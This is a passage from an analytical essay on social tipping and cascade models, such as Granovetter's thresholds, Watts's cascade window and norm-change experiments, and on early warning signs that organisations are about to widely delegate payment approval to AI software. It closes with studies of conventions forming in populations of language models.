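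Suppose a free trial briefly adds 100 delegating organisations to a very large population at equilibrium. When the trial ends they go back to human review, but by then others have seen them and delegated. The number of others is 100 times s, the slope of F at the equilibrium. If thresholds average 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, s is 0.39, so 39 others delegate. In the next round 15 replace those 39, and in the round after that 6 replace the 15. With a standard deviation of 12 points, s is 0.72 and the numbers are 72, 52 and 37.

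In practice, random events disturb the share all the time. If d(t) is its distance from equilibrium in round t, and e(t) is a new random disturbance, then

d(t+1) = s × d(t) + e(t).

In the long run, the variance of d is the same from one round to the next. Call it V, and write v for the variance of e. The new disturbance has nothing to do with the old distance, so V = s²V + v, which gives

V = v / (1 − s²).

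The covariance between d(t) and d(t+1) is sV, so the correlation between one round and the next, called the autocorrelation, is s. As s approaches 1, the share swings more widely around its equilibrium and each round resembles the previous one more closely.

The table shows how these quantities change as the spread of thresholds widens towards the critical standard deviation of 12.22, with the average held at 25 per cent.

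| Standard deviation of thresholds | Equilibrium share (%) | Slope s (also the autocorrelation) | Variance V as a multiple of v | Rounds until less than a tenth of a disturbance remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 12.1 | 4.6 | 0.79 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 5.8 | 25 |

Most of the change comes very late. By the time a population that starts at a standard deviation of 8 reaches 12, it has covered 95 per cent of the distance to the critical point, but the variance has only doubled. Masuda (2026) gives the general reason in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*. Near a tipping point where a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge, as they do here, the speed of recovery falls in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance, so it only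 halves when three-quarters of that distance is gone.

An observer would also need a lot of data. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, suggest that a reliable estimate of a standard deviation ideally takes 50 or more samples under unchanged conditions. If organisations review their payment controls every quarter, collecting 50 samples takes more than twelve years. Even then, the standard error of the autocorrelation would be about 0.13 at a standard deviation of 11 and 0.10 at 12, so two such records could only just distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.39 from one of 0.72.

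The problem is worse among 100 organisations, where the equilibrium is about two delegators in one case and four in the other. If organisations occasionally change their minds at random, the variance also rises as more of them delegate. This effect alone would more than double v between standard deviations of 11 and 12, so a rise in variance is weaker evidence of slowing down than a rise in autocorrelation.

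### Larger small cascades in Watts's model

If delegation is permanent, there is no recovery to measure. The 100 trial customers and the 39 organisations that followed them keep delegating, so the share stays at its new level however close the population is to tipping. The slope s still matters because it determines the size of the lasting increase. By the iterated series described earlier, each additional delegator raises the total by 1.6 at a standard deviation of 11, by 3.6 at 12 and by 11 at 12.2. An observer of one-way adoption should therefore look at how many others follow each new adopter.

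In Watts's model nobody ever goes back, and he derived a formula for the corresponding quantity. Pick an organisation at random and count the members of the vulnerable cluster it belongs to, or zero if it is stable. The average count is

⟨n⟩ = P + z_v² / (z − Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k),

where P is the share of organisations that are vulnerable and z_v is the sum of k ρ_k p_k over all degrees k. The denominator is zero exactly where the cascade condition begins to hold, so the average grows without limit as the population approaches the cascade window from outside.

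Vulnerable clusters are hard to observe, but as they grow, the average number of organisations that follow a randomly placed pilot also rises. Below the cascade condition, that average is z_v / (1 − g), where g is the gain ratio. The table gives both quantities for a threshold of 0.18, where the window's dense edge lies at a mean degree of about 5.76.

| Mean degree z | Gain ratio g | Average vulnerable cluster | Average number of organisations following one pilot |
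|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 6.5 | 0.73 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 6.0 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 18 |
| 5.8 | 0.99 | 40 | 128 |

The last column is larger because a pilot typically has six or more neighbours, and each may lead into a different cluster. The same growth occurs at the sparse edge, where a pilot brings in about eight followers at a mean degree of 0.9.

So in theory, a population approaching the window gives a warning before any global cascade is possible. This is more encouraging than Watts's emphasis on how stable such systems look, but he was describing populations already inside the window. Records of pilots across an economy might show the average number of followers rising from three to five to eighteen as organisations came to rely on fewer peers.

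This is harder to use than the table suggests, partly because the average depends heavily on a few large cascades. At a mean degree of 6, the standard deviation of the number of followers is about 42, more than twice the average, so a sample of twenty pilots would have a standard error of about 9. A sample that small would often fail to distinguish an average of 18 from one of 5.

The average size of failed pilots also falls again inside the window. At a mean degree of 5.5, 38 per cent of pilots set off a global cascade, and the 62 per cent that fail bring in about 14 followers on average. Pilots have the same average in a population with a mean degree between 6.0 and 6.1, where no global cascade is possible. Someone who had seen only failed pilots could not tell from their average size whether a global cascade was possible. Seeing the average rise and then fall would be more informative,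 but the fall is easy to mistake for a return to safety.

The warning also depends on the population approaching the window gradually. Suppose organisations observe 5.5 others on average and share a threshold of 0.21. Those that observe up to four others are vulnerable, and a pilot brings in about two followers. If the threshold falls to 0.20, those that observe five become vulnerable too, and the population is suddenly inside the window without passing through the stage at which pilots bring in 18 or 128 others. If thresholds differ between organisations, the approach is smoother, because fewer become vulnerable at the same moment.

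### What starts the cascade

Knowing that a population is inside the window is not enough to predict which pilot will succeed. In Watts's model, only someone with a complete map of links and thresholds could tell the successful shock from the failures in advance. It is unclear how much a partial map, such as a list of each pilot customer's closest peers, would help.

Whitney's earlier paper, *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, suggests that the answer is not very much. He ran more than 4,000 trials on each of several random networks just beyond the dense edge of the theoretical cascade region. Most seeds had little or no effect, but roughly one in several hundred converted the whole network.

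Whitney found that contact with a large vulnerable cluster is a poor guide to whether a seed is dangerous. In one network of 10,000 nodes, where no vulnerable cluster had more than 21 members, a cascade that converted every node began with a seed that tipped only two vulnerable nodes. Seeds linked only to the largest vulnerable cluster rarely started a full cascade. Seeds whose only vulnerable neighbours were isolated, meaning that they had no vulnerable neighbours of their own, never did. About 45 per cent of vulnerable nodes were isolated in this way.

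The outcome depended on whether the cascade could spread to another cluster through a shared stable neighbour. To spot this, a regulator would need to know the peers of a pilot customer's peers, and how many examples each of them needed. Payment controls are mostly private, so collecting this information seems infeasible.

Industry-wide averages don't solve the problem either. Whitney generated random networks with the same size and mean degree and found that they differed greatly in the number of these connecting patterns and the size of their largest vulnerable cluster. He concluded that measures based on averages were unlikely to reveal which networks were susceptible. Two industries near the cascade boundary could therefore match on every published statistic and still respond very differently to the same pilot.

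### A cascade already under way

Since the trigger is so hard to identify in advance, an observer may do better to watch what happens after the first few adoptions. But a cascade that is about to spread everywhere can look for some time like one that is ending.

In Granovetter's model this is the slow stretch just past the critical point, when the share of adopters passes the level where the low equilibrium used to be. With an average threshold of 25 per cent, adoption takes roughly 10 divided by the square root of D rounds to go from zero to nearly full, where D is the standard deviation of thresholds minus 12.22, in percentage points. That gives about 11 rounds at a standard deviation of 13, 19 at 12.5 and 36 at 12.3.

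In a large population whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 12.2, 4.2 per cent have delegated after five rounds. If the standard deviation is 12.5, 5.3 per cent have. Growth has slowed in every round in both populations, but the first will stop at 5.5 per cent. In the second, growth falls to a low of 0.43 percentage points around round 7, then picks up, reaching 0.75 points in round 12 and 37 points in round 18.

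Someone who noticed growth picking up by round 12 would have about six rounds before most of the population had delegated. That could be useful warning for an industry that reviews its controls once a quarter, which would have a year and a half. But an increase in growth from 0.43 to 0.75 points can't be seen among 100 organisations, where the smallest possible change is a whole point. In a small industry, several rounds could easily pass with no new delegator.

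In Watts's simulations, the average time a cascade took to finish also rose sharply at both edges of the window, and he treated this as a sign that each edge is a phase transition. The slowdown follows from the gain ratio. At a mean degree of 3 the ratio is 1.94, so the number of newly exposed links almost doubles with each step. At 5.7 it is about 1.03, and doubling takes more than 20 steps. Near the dense edge, the rare cascade that succeeds therefore starts slowly, which gives people time to respond if they recognise it.

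Whitney found cascades that are even more misleading, because the number of new adopters falls almost to zero before it grows rapidly. He called this "near death". It occurs outside the window in which a single seed can set off a cascade, when a larger seed is close to the minimum size needed. One set of simulations used 4,500 nodes with an average of 11.5 neighbours each. Nodes with up to four neighbours needed one of them to adopt first, those with five to eight needed two, and so on.

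| Number of nodes in the seed | Runs in which the whole network, or nearly all of it, adopted (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0 |
| 210 | 0 |
| 220 | 30 |
| 230 | 90 |
| 240 | 100 |

With a seed of 220 initial adopters, the number of new adopters fell at first and stayed close to zero for several steps. The cascade usually then ended, but in three runs out of ten it recovered and spread across the network. All the runs used the same network and seed size, but the initial adopters were chosen at random each time. Numbers at a given step often varied by 30 to 50 per cent between runs, and a slightly more favourable draw was enough to keep the cascade going.

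Whitney traced the difference to the number of nodes that needed exactly one more adopting neighbour. When a cascade is nearly dead, only one or two nodes adopt at each step, so hardly any node gains two adopting neighbours at once, and almost the only nodes that can follow are those that are one short. In this network, a new adopter had on average 7.25 links through which it could still influence others. If 620 of the 4,500 nodes are one short, each of those links has a 13.8 per cent chance of reaching one, so each new adopter brings in, on average, one more (7.25 × 0.138 = 1). Almost all the cascades in which the number of nodes one short passed 620 swept the network, and almost all the others died.

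The number of organisations one adopter short of their threshold is a better measure than the pace of adoption, because it may still be growing during a quiet stretch, when there is little adoption to observe. For delegation, this suggests asking organisations whether one more peer would persuade them, which is easier to answer than a question about exact thresholds. A regulator also should not treat a few quiet quarters after a large product launch as proof that delegation has stopped spreading.

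Whitney's earlier paper offers another warning sign, adoption by stable nodes. In the cascades that went on to convert everyone, these nodes began to adopt within the first few steps. If they did not, the cascade always died. Once more stable than vulnerable nodes adopted in a single step, the cascade always spread to the whole network. In one documented case, 155 stable nodes had adopted by the twelfth step, compared with 145 of the 552 vulnerable ones. The equivalent for delegation would be cautious organisations that held out after seeing one peer delegate but begin to follow after seeing a second. These trials used random networks near one edge of the window, so the exact rule may not carry over, but it seems sound to reason that a cascade can't get far if only the easily persuaded join it.

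### Sudden shocks and fast drift

All the signs of susceptibility depend on a population approaching its tipping point slowly, so a sudden change in conditions may come without warning. Take the large population with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 11, which recovers from small disturbances within about three rounds. If a court ruling settles the question of liability and lowers every threshold by three points overnight, the average falls to 22, below the critical average of 23.1. Nearly everyone will then delegate, even though every measurement the day before would have shown a population that recovered quickly.

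MacLaren and colleagues accept this limit. They point out that if a sudden change in conditions causes the jump, no useful signal can exist before the conditions change. They also simulated two kinds of large jump that happen without critical slowing down, and their signals gave no warning of either.

A sudden increase in adoption can also tip a group without any change in thresholds. At a standard deviation of 11, the share would have to jump from 1.7 per cent to above the unstable equilibrium at about 12 per cent. At 12, it would have to jump only from 4.0 to above 8.6 per cent, and at 12.2 from 5.5 to above 7.0. Populations near the critical point are therefore easier to tip by accident, and small ones may tip before the clearest signals appear. If chance alone moved the total among 100 organisations by about two each round, the formula for V implies typical swings of about three at a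 standard deviation of 12, where a swing of five would be enough to tip the group. The group would probably tip before its standard deviation reached 12.2, where the autocorrelation is 0.91. Masuda similarly warns that his own results describe the last stretch before the tipping point and may not apply if noise has already pushed the system out of its stable state.

Steady drift also causes trouble if it is fast compared with the rounds. Suppose cheaper software lowers every threshold by a tenth of a percentage point per round. The average falls from 25 to the critical 23.1 in 19 rounds, so an observer who needs 50 rounds under constant conditions for a single estimate cannot get one. Using fewer rounds makes the estimate noisier, while a longer record mixes different conditions. Delegation seems especially exposed to this problem because the price and reliability of AI software change quickly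 and companies revise their payment controls slowly.

### Choosing which organisations to watch

If long records are hard to obtain, an observer might learn more by choosing carefully which organisations to watch. Researchers have used simulated networks to study which nodes to watch, mostly with models from ecology, climate science, epidemiology and genetics. Each node has a continuous value, such as the size of a species' population, which its neighbours and random noise push up or down. A slowly changing condition eventually makes some nodes jump to a different state.

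*Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda, 2023) compared signals from all the nodes in a network with signals from selected groups of "sentinel" nodes, some as small as five. Small groups could do as well as the whole network, or better. A node far from its own tipping point adds little except noise, so including it can weaken the signal.

Some nodes jumped much earlier than others. The most informative group of nodes changed after each jump, and it also depended on whether values were rising or falling. The natural choice is the nodes that receive the most input from their neighbours when conditions push values upwards, and those that receive the least when values fall. A regulator who chose ten companies to monitor at the start and never replaced them might therefore be watching the wrong ones when a later jump approached.

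In *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025) found that the average of the individual nodes' variances was generally a better signal than the covariance between pairs of nodes. Covariance might also be expected to work, because organisations' behaviour might become more closely correlated if they respond more strongly to one another as a tipping point approaches. Yu and colleagues scored each signal by how much its average changed between a point far from tipping and one close to it, divided by the sampling error of that change.

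In the four-node chain, the best nodes to watch depended mainly on where the noise was. When the two end nodes received very little noise, their variances together scored 7.8, and adding the covariance between them reduced the score to 6.8. When the end nodes received much more noise than the middle ones, the two middle nodes were the best choice, scoring 5.7. By analogy, a company whose use of automatic payments swings with every acquisition or change of software would be a poor sentinel, however influential it was.

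These methods reduce the number of organisations to watch, but an observer must still sample each one many times. Yu and colleagues assumed 100 samples per node in the four-node examples, and MacLaren and colleagues took 250 in the 2023 simulations. A quarterly survey would take 25 years to collect 100 samples.

### Reading the whole network at one moment

An alternative is to observe every node once and calculate a statistic across them. The 2025 study by MacLaren and colleagues tested this approach on 35 irregular networks, 30 of them taken from real data, using four models and ten combinations of model and changing condition. In each series of simulations, the researchers gradually changed the condition until the first node jumped, and calculated six statistics from a single snapshot at each stage.

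A statistic counted as successful if it rose at least twice as steeply near the tipping point as it had at the start, or if it first fell and then rose at least as steeply as it had fallen. The next table gives the success rates for five of the six statistics alongside Masuda's theoretical results for the final approach to a tipping point. It omits the standard deviation, which had a success rate of 53.7 per cent and behaved much like the variance.

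| Statistic across nodes | Success rate in simulations (%), MacLaren and colleagues | Behaviour very close to the tipping point, Masuda |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) | 76.3 | Usually levels off |
| Skewness (how lopsided the values are) | 69.4 | Settles at a fixed size, but with either sign |
| Variance | 54.3 | Grows without limit, unless all nodes move together |
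| Moran's I (how closely neighbours resemble each other) | 48.0 | Settles at a value that depends on the network |
| Kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are) | 42.3 | Settles at a value that depends on the network |

The two columns seem to disagree, since the statistics that perform best in the simulations do not include the one that grows without limit in theory. Masuda explains that the variance across nodes comes partly from lasting differences between the nodes, which exist even without noise, and partly from random fluctuations. Only the fluctuations grow without limit, and until very close to the tipping point the lasting differences can hide them or even make the total variance fall.

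In the simulations, the coefficient of variation often rose because the nodes nearest to tipping, typically the best connected when values were rising, pulled away from the rest. This rise is a real early sign, but it comes from lasting differences between nodes and depends on the network and on what is changing. On a regular grid, where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, skewness worked as a warning sign in only two of the ten combinations.

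The test behind the 76 per cent success rate also relied on knowing when the first jump came. The researchers chose each range of conditions so that it contained a tipping point, and they compared the start of each series with the five stages just before that jump. An observer in the middle of events would not know which five stages were the last before a jump. MacLaren and colleagues say they did not provide a rule for when to raise the alarm.

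The 76 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often the same pattern appears when no tipping follows. Suppose five industries out of 100 are approaching a tipping point, and a signal detects four of them but also goes off in a fifth of the others. The signal would produce four correct alarms and 19 false ones. The false-alarm rate is invented, but with tipping this rare, even a much lower rate would make most alarms false.

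A larger network does not make the snapshot's variance more reliable. Masuda shows that near the tipping point, the nodes' fluctuations come mostly from one shared random movement. The size of that movement differs from one snapshot to the next, and adding nodes only measures the same movement again. The standard deviation of the variance therefore approaches 1.4 times its average, whatever the number of nodes. This implies that about a quarter of single snapshots taken near the tipping point would show less than a tenth of the average variance, even if they covered thousands of organisations.

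One remedy for the lasting differences is to subtract each node's average over an earlier, safer period. Masuda finds that this removes the initial differences but keeps the growing fluctuations, which helps explain why it had improved the variance as a warning sign in earlier simulations. It doesn't fix skewness, kurtosis or Moran's I. It also can't help if all nodes respond identically, because their shared movement shifts the average without changing the spread between them. If every organisation in an industry followed the same published adoption figure and reacted to it alike, the observer would need to track that figure over time instead of comparing organisations.

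A more basic difficulty in applying any of these methods to delegation is that they don't model threshold adoption. Their nodes have continuous values that fluctuate and recover, whereas organisations in the models of Granovetter and Watts either delegate or don't. For a yes-or-no choice, the variance across organisations is essentially r(1 − r), where r is the share delegating, so it adds nothing to a simple count. The same is true of the coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis. The coefficient of variation even moves the wrong way for a warning sign, falling from 7.6 to 4.9 as the share delegating rises from 1.7 to 4 per cent. Of the statistics in the table, only Moran's I adds information, because it shows whether delegators cluster together.

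A graded measure might avoid this problem. An observer could record the share of each organisation's payments, by value, that software approves without review. That share can rise and fall, so it could recover more slowly or swing more widely in organisations that have not yet fully committed. It is unclear whether this would happen before a cascade, because a company might keep the share at zero until the day it delegates everything.

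The advice on which organisations to watch may not carry over either. In the simulated systems, influence adds up over neighbours, so when values are rising the best-connected nodes usually tip first. In Watts's model, nodes respond to the share of their neighbours that have adopted, so with equal thresholds the least connected tip first. Watching well-connected organisations would therefore suit industries in which the number of adopting peers matters more than their share.

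## Controlled experiments on thresholds and tipping

The warning signs described so far assume that people respond to how many others have adopted, and that a small change in that number can tip a group. Controlled experiments can test both assumptions. They show that participants have thresholds, and in one large experiment a threshold model correctly predicted, for 23 of 24 groups, whether the group would tip. The same model was much less reliable once participants learned what the others wanted.

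### Measuring thresholds one person at a time

A threshold describes what someone would do in situations that mostly never arise, so a single adoption cannot reveal it. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) addressed this by asking each participant for a decision in every situation. They recruited 399 people online and showed each person seven "products", which were urns of 40 balls. Participants could refuse a product and receive a guaranteed 100 points, or adopt it and draw one ball, worth 300 points if blue and nothing if orange.

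For each product, participants said whether they would adopt it if none, one, two, three or all of four other participants did. Lazzaro and colleagues later assigned each participant four peers, counted how many of those peers adopted the product, and based the participant's payment on the decision recorded for that number. Participants therefore gained nothing by misreporting.

Blue balls made up 90 per cent of the visible balls in attractive products and 50 per cent in unattractive ones. The researchers also hid the colours of none, a quarter, half or all of the balls in a product, to vary how uncertain the odds were.

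In 92.9 per cent of cases, a participant who adopted at one number of peers also adopted at every higher number, so a single threshold described the answers. How many people looked to others depended on the product. For the attractive urn with every ball visible, only 14.0 per cent had a threshold of one to four peers, and nearly everyone else decided without regard to the others. The figure rose to 57.6 per cent when half the balls were hidden, but was 51.9 per cent when all were hidden because more people refused outright. By Granovetter's criterion, his model is close to being of little interest for an obvious bargain but is quite relevant to an uncertain one.

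This matters for delegation because AI software may become easier to judge. While nobody knows how often a payments system errs, many organisations may wait for others to delegate first. If independent tests later showed that the system was clearly cheaper and safer than human reviewers, most might delegate on that evidence alone. Adoption would also rise quickly then, but few organisations would be responding to one another.

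Uncertainty made thresholds higher as well as more common. Among people who adopted the attractive product at some level of peer adoption, the average threshold was 0.30 peers out of four with nothing hidden and 1.59 with half the balls hidden. For an unattractive product with nothing hidden, the average was 1.83. The last figure is surprising, because participants knew the odds and other people's choices could not add information about them. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that participants may have been close to indifferent, unsure how much they valued the gamble, or inclined to conform. Finance directors might therefore still look at what their competitors do even if error rates for payments software were published.

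Thresholds also varied widely between people facing the same product. The product's features and the participants' measured traits explained 35 per cent of the variation in thresholds among adopters, and allowing for each participant's general tendency to have a high or low threshold raised this to 60 per cent. Lazzaro and colleagues conclude that risk-averse people need to see more peers adopt, but the estimated effect is 0.08 of a peer per standard deviation of risk aversion, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Risk aversion had a clearer effect on whether people adopted at all. An organisation's threshold would probably also be difficult to predict from its known characteristics.

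The researchers then gave the measured thresholds to simulated people with four neighbours each and started adoption with one linked pair. Attractive products spread further as the researchers added long-range links, provided no more than half the balls were hidden. The unattractive products and the fully hidden one hardly spread.

Watts's cascade condition gives much the same answer. On a random network in which everyone has four neighbours, the gain ratio is three times the share of people whom one adopter is enough to persuade, so a global cascade requires that share to exceed a third. For the attractive product the share was 82.7 per cent with nothing hidden and 35.8 per cent with half hidden, which gives gain ratios of about 2.5 and 1.07. The product therefore only just meets the condition when half is hidden. The simulations probably understate how far the other products would spread,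 because nobody in them reconsiders until a neighbour has adopted, including people who would adopt unprompted.

The result would differ if everyone watched everyone and the 57.6 per cent who respond to others had thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The slope of F would then be about 0.58 throughout, so each additional adopter would lead to about 2.4 adopters in total, including the first, and no sudden jump could occur.

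The design has several limits, most of which Lazzaro and colleagues acknowledge. The screen listed the five situations in increasing order, which may have encouraged consistent thresholds. Participants answered all at once, so nobody experienced a cascade, and choosing a lottery does not affect anyone's reputation. Because there were always four peers, the experiment cannot show whether people respond to the number of adopters or to their share, which determines whether Watts's window has an upper edge.

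### Overturning a convention with a committed minority

Measured thresholds do not show that a group will tip. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested for tipping among 194 people recruited online and randomly assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members of a group each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices and did not know their group's size.

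Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who used the same alternative name in every round whatever their partners did. Each of the five trials had one group with less than 25 per cent confederates and one with 25 per cent or more.

None of the five smaller minorities succeeded. On average, 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name in the final round, and converts tended to return to the old one. The five larger minorities all won over most of the ordinary participants, with those of 25 to 27 per cent converting 72 to 100 per cent of them and one of 31 per cent converting everyone. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

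Centola and colleagues explain why a quarter is enough, even though anyone who wants to match a partner should use the majority's name. In their model, people choose whichever name would have earned the most against the partners they remember, about 12 in this experiment. Both names earn the same for a match, so people choose the one that most of those partners used. The chance that at least seven of the last 12 partners used the new name is about 1.4 per cent if 25 per cent of partners use it, and about 0.07 per cent if 15 per cent do. Each person who switches after an unusual run of partners makes such runs more likely for everyone else.

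Individuals switch when most of the partners they remember used the new name, so 25 per cent is the group's tipping point, not anyone's personal threshold. The group tips well before the new name has a majority overall because small samples vary, and some people will by chance remember mostly partners who used it. Watts's networks are easier to tip than Granovetter's crowd for a similar reason, since each person sees only a few others. The model also implies that people with shorter memories are easier to tip, though the minority needed stays well below half even when they remember more than 100 interactions.

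In the model, the tipping point for large populations is 24.3 per cent. This agrees well with the experiment, but Centola and colleagues set the model's memory length from the same participants' behaviour, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The data show only that the tipping point in this game lay between 21 per cent, the largest minority that failed, and 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not universal, and estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3 to 40 per cent.

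### Predicting which groups will tip

Centola and colleagues put instigators into their groups, whereas Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, let participants decide whether to go first. The 2020 study divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies" of 20 people (ten in one condition). In every period each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. In each later period, anyone who still earned more from blue had a 10 per cent chance of switching permanently to earning more from green, and everyone knew this.

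Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had made the rarer choice. Let b be the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour and p the largest possible penalty. When a share q of the group chooses green, a student who chooses it expects to lose p(1 − 2q) more in penalties than one who chooses blue. Switching therefore pays immediately once b is at least that large, which happens at

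q = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold. It is a property of the payoffs and the same for the whole group. Some students will switch earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. If student i expects to bring it forward by γ_i rounds, that student's own threshold is

f_i = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ_i) × b/p.

A student whose threshold is zero or less will go first. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the experiment that γ has a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. With a tipping threshold of 43 per cent, b/p is 0.14 and only the roughly 1 per cent of students with γ above about 6.1 will go first. With a tipping threshold of 30 per cent, b/p is 0.40 and the about 55 per cent of students with γ above 1.5 will go first. The model therefore implies that change is almost certain when the tipping threshold is below about 35 per cent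 and very unlikely when it is above.

The table shows what happened in the nine conditions, each with six groups.

| What the experimenters changed | Tipping threshold (%) | Groups that switched to green, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43 | 0 |
| Larger reward for choosing the preferred colour | 30 | 6 |
| Smaller penalty for mismatching | 23 | 5 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40 on average | 1 |
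| Poll of preferences, with published results | 43 | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43 | 4 |
| Groups of ten | 43 | 3 |
| Prize for those who led the change | 43 | 3 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43 | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. It was wrong only about the group that failed to switch at a tipping threshold of 23 per cent. Its predictions were also accurate when the researchers estimated γ from half the conditions and applied it to the rest. The model gave the right result for all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups as well.

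This is a success, since half of the 24 groups switched and guessing would have been right about half the time. But the experimenters set the three thresholds at 23, 30 and 43 per cent, all some distance from the critical 35 per cent, where prediction is hardest. The model also predicted only whether a group would switch, which is easier than predicting when.

The last five rows are harder for the model to explain. From the payoffs alone, a forecaster would have expected no change in any of these 30 groups, yet 16 switched. Andreoni and colleagues explain this by estimating that γ was 345 per cent higher with the poll and 258 per cent higher with public information. This is a reasonable explanation, but they could measure the increase only after seeing what the groups did. Expectations can thus change the outcome even if the payoffs stay the same.

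The poll also suggests that surveying organisations about delegation could be risky. It took place in period 14, when about three-quarters of a group would have come to prefer green, and it revealed only what people already wanted. Five of the six polled groups then switched to green, compared with none of the six baseline groups. A published survey showing that most finance directors would like to stop reviewing payments could set off the cascade it was meant to detect, so the regulator might do better to keep the answers confidential.

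### Groups that stayed in a norm they disliked

In the baseline condition, nearly everyone eventually preferred green, but nobody switched for good. The VoxEU column *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by the same researchers, reports that the share choosing green never exceeded 20 per cent in any of the six groups. Each student did better by waiting for the others to switch, although all would have gained if everyone had switched at once. The column also reports ten switches out of twelve for the poll and public information combined, while the counts in the working paper add up to nine.

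Groups did no better when they could set the penalty themselves. A low penalty would have reduced the loss from trying green, but participants raised it over time, and five of the six groups stayed with blue. Participants who still preferred blue were the first to punish deviation. Those who preferred green then joined them, apparently to avoid losses from mismatching during a transition, and were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing heavily themselves.

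Most people who tried to lead a change would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than others did. Offering a prize for leading produced a group of instigators in all six societies where it was tried, but only three switched. The prize did not motivate the slightly more cautious people who had to follow for a society to switch.

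Such a trap could work in either direction for delegation. Companies might keep reviewing payments long after most of them would rather stop. Once nearly all had stopped, they might be caught in Hila's lock-in instead, where the penalty for resuming reviews would come from customers who now expected same-day payment.

In a commentary on the experiment, *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, Efferson (2021) judges that the model did an outstanding job of predicting tipping in the conditions that changed the payoffs. He adds that it does not cover populations in which two groups have built their identities around opposite behaviours. Thresholds will then bunch at two extremes, and there may be no tipping point. If one group's identity depends on differing from the other, persuading the other group to change will only entrench the first. A bank that advertises its human checking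 might likewise become more committed to it as its rivals automate.

### Running the same history more than once

Nobody can rerun an industry's history to see how much of the outcome was chance, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran separate copies of a music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard before. Some chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers divided the rest among the copies and showed them how often earlier participants in their own copy had downloaded each song. All the copies offered the same songs to similar people, so differences between them came from early choices that later participants copied.

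Stronger social influence made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and it made success harder to predict. The best songs (as judged by people who chose independently) rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that any other result was possible.

In a later version of the experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants used a market in which the researchers had inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A software vendor that exaggerated how many customers let its product approve payments might likewise gain the customers it had claimed.

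The comparison with delegation is limited because people downloading music choose among many songs and gain nothing from matching anyone else's taste. The experiment is therefore probably a better guide to which supplier's system wins than to whether organisations delegate at all. If ten similar industries all handed their payments to AI, they might well settle on different products, and an analyst looking at only one industry would be tempted to explain the winner by its quality. The researchers could see the differences between copies only because they had several to compare, whereas someone forecasting delegation in one economy has only one.

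### Populations of language models

If companies let AI agents deal with other companies' agents, the agents' own conventions will matter, and agents might tip more or less easily than people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted the naming experiment for language models. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter of the alphabet as a name. Agents gained 100 points for matching and lost 50 for failing to match. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions and its score, but did not mention that it belonged to a population.

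With ten letters to choose from, the agents of each of the four models settled on a shared letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents with no memory showed no preference. In the two-letter case that Ashery and colleagues studied most closely, agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. But they reacted slightly differently when the two letters were swapped in their histories, and over many interactions this made one letter win more often, a bias that a developer testing agents one at a time would have missed.

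The researchers then introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter, as Centola and colleagues had done with people. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b-Chat (16 in a group of 24). It took more committed agents to overturn the letter that the group was inclined to favour. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

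As with people, a committed minority of agents can therefore overturn a settled convention, but no single figure describes how large it must be. The human range of 21 to 25 per cent lies inside the range for models, but the models' range is too wide for the overlap to mean much. The comparison is also rough because Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only when 95 per cent of recent interactions succeeded, while Centola and colleagues required more than half of the ordinary participants to switch. Memory doesn't explain the high figure for Llama 2, because in Centola and colleagues' model a group that remembers five interactions should be easier to tip than people who remember 12.

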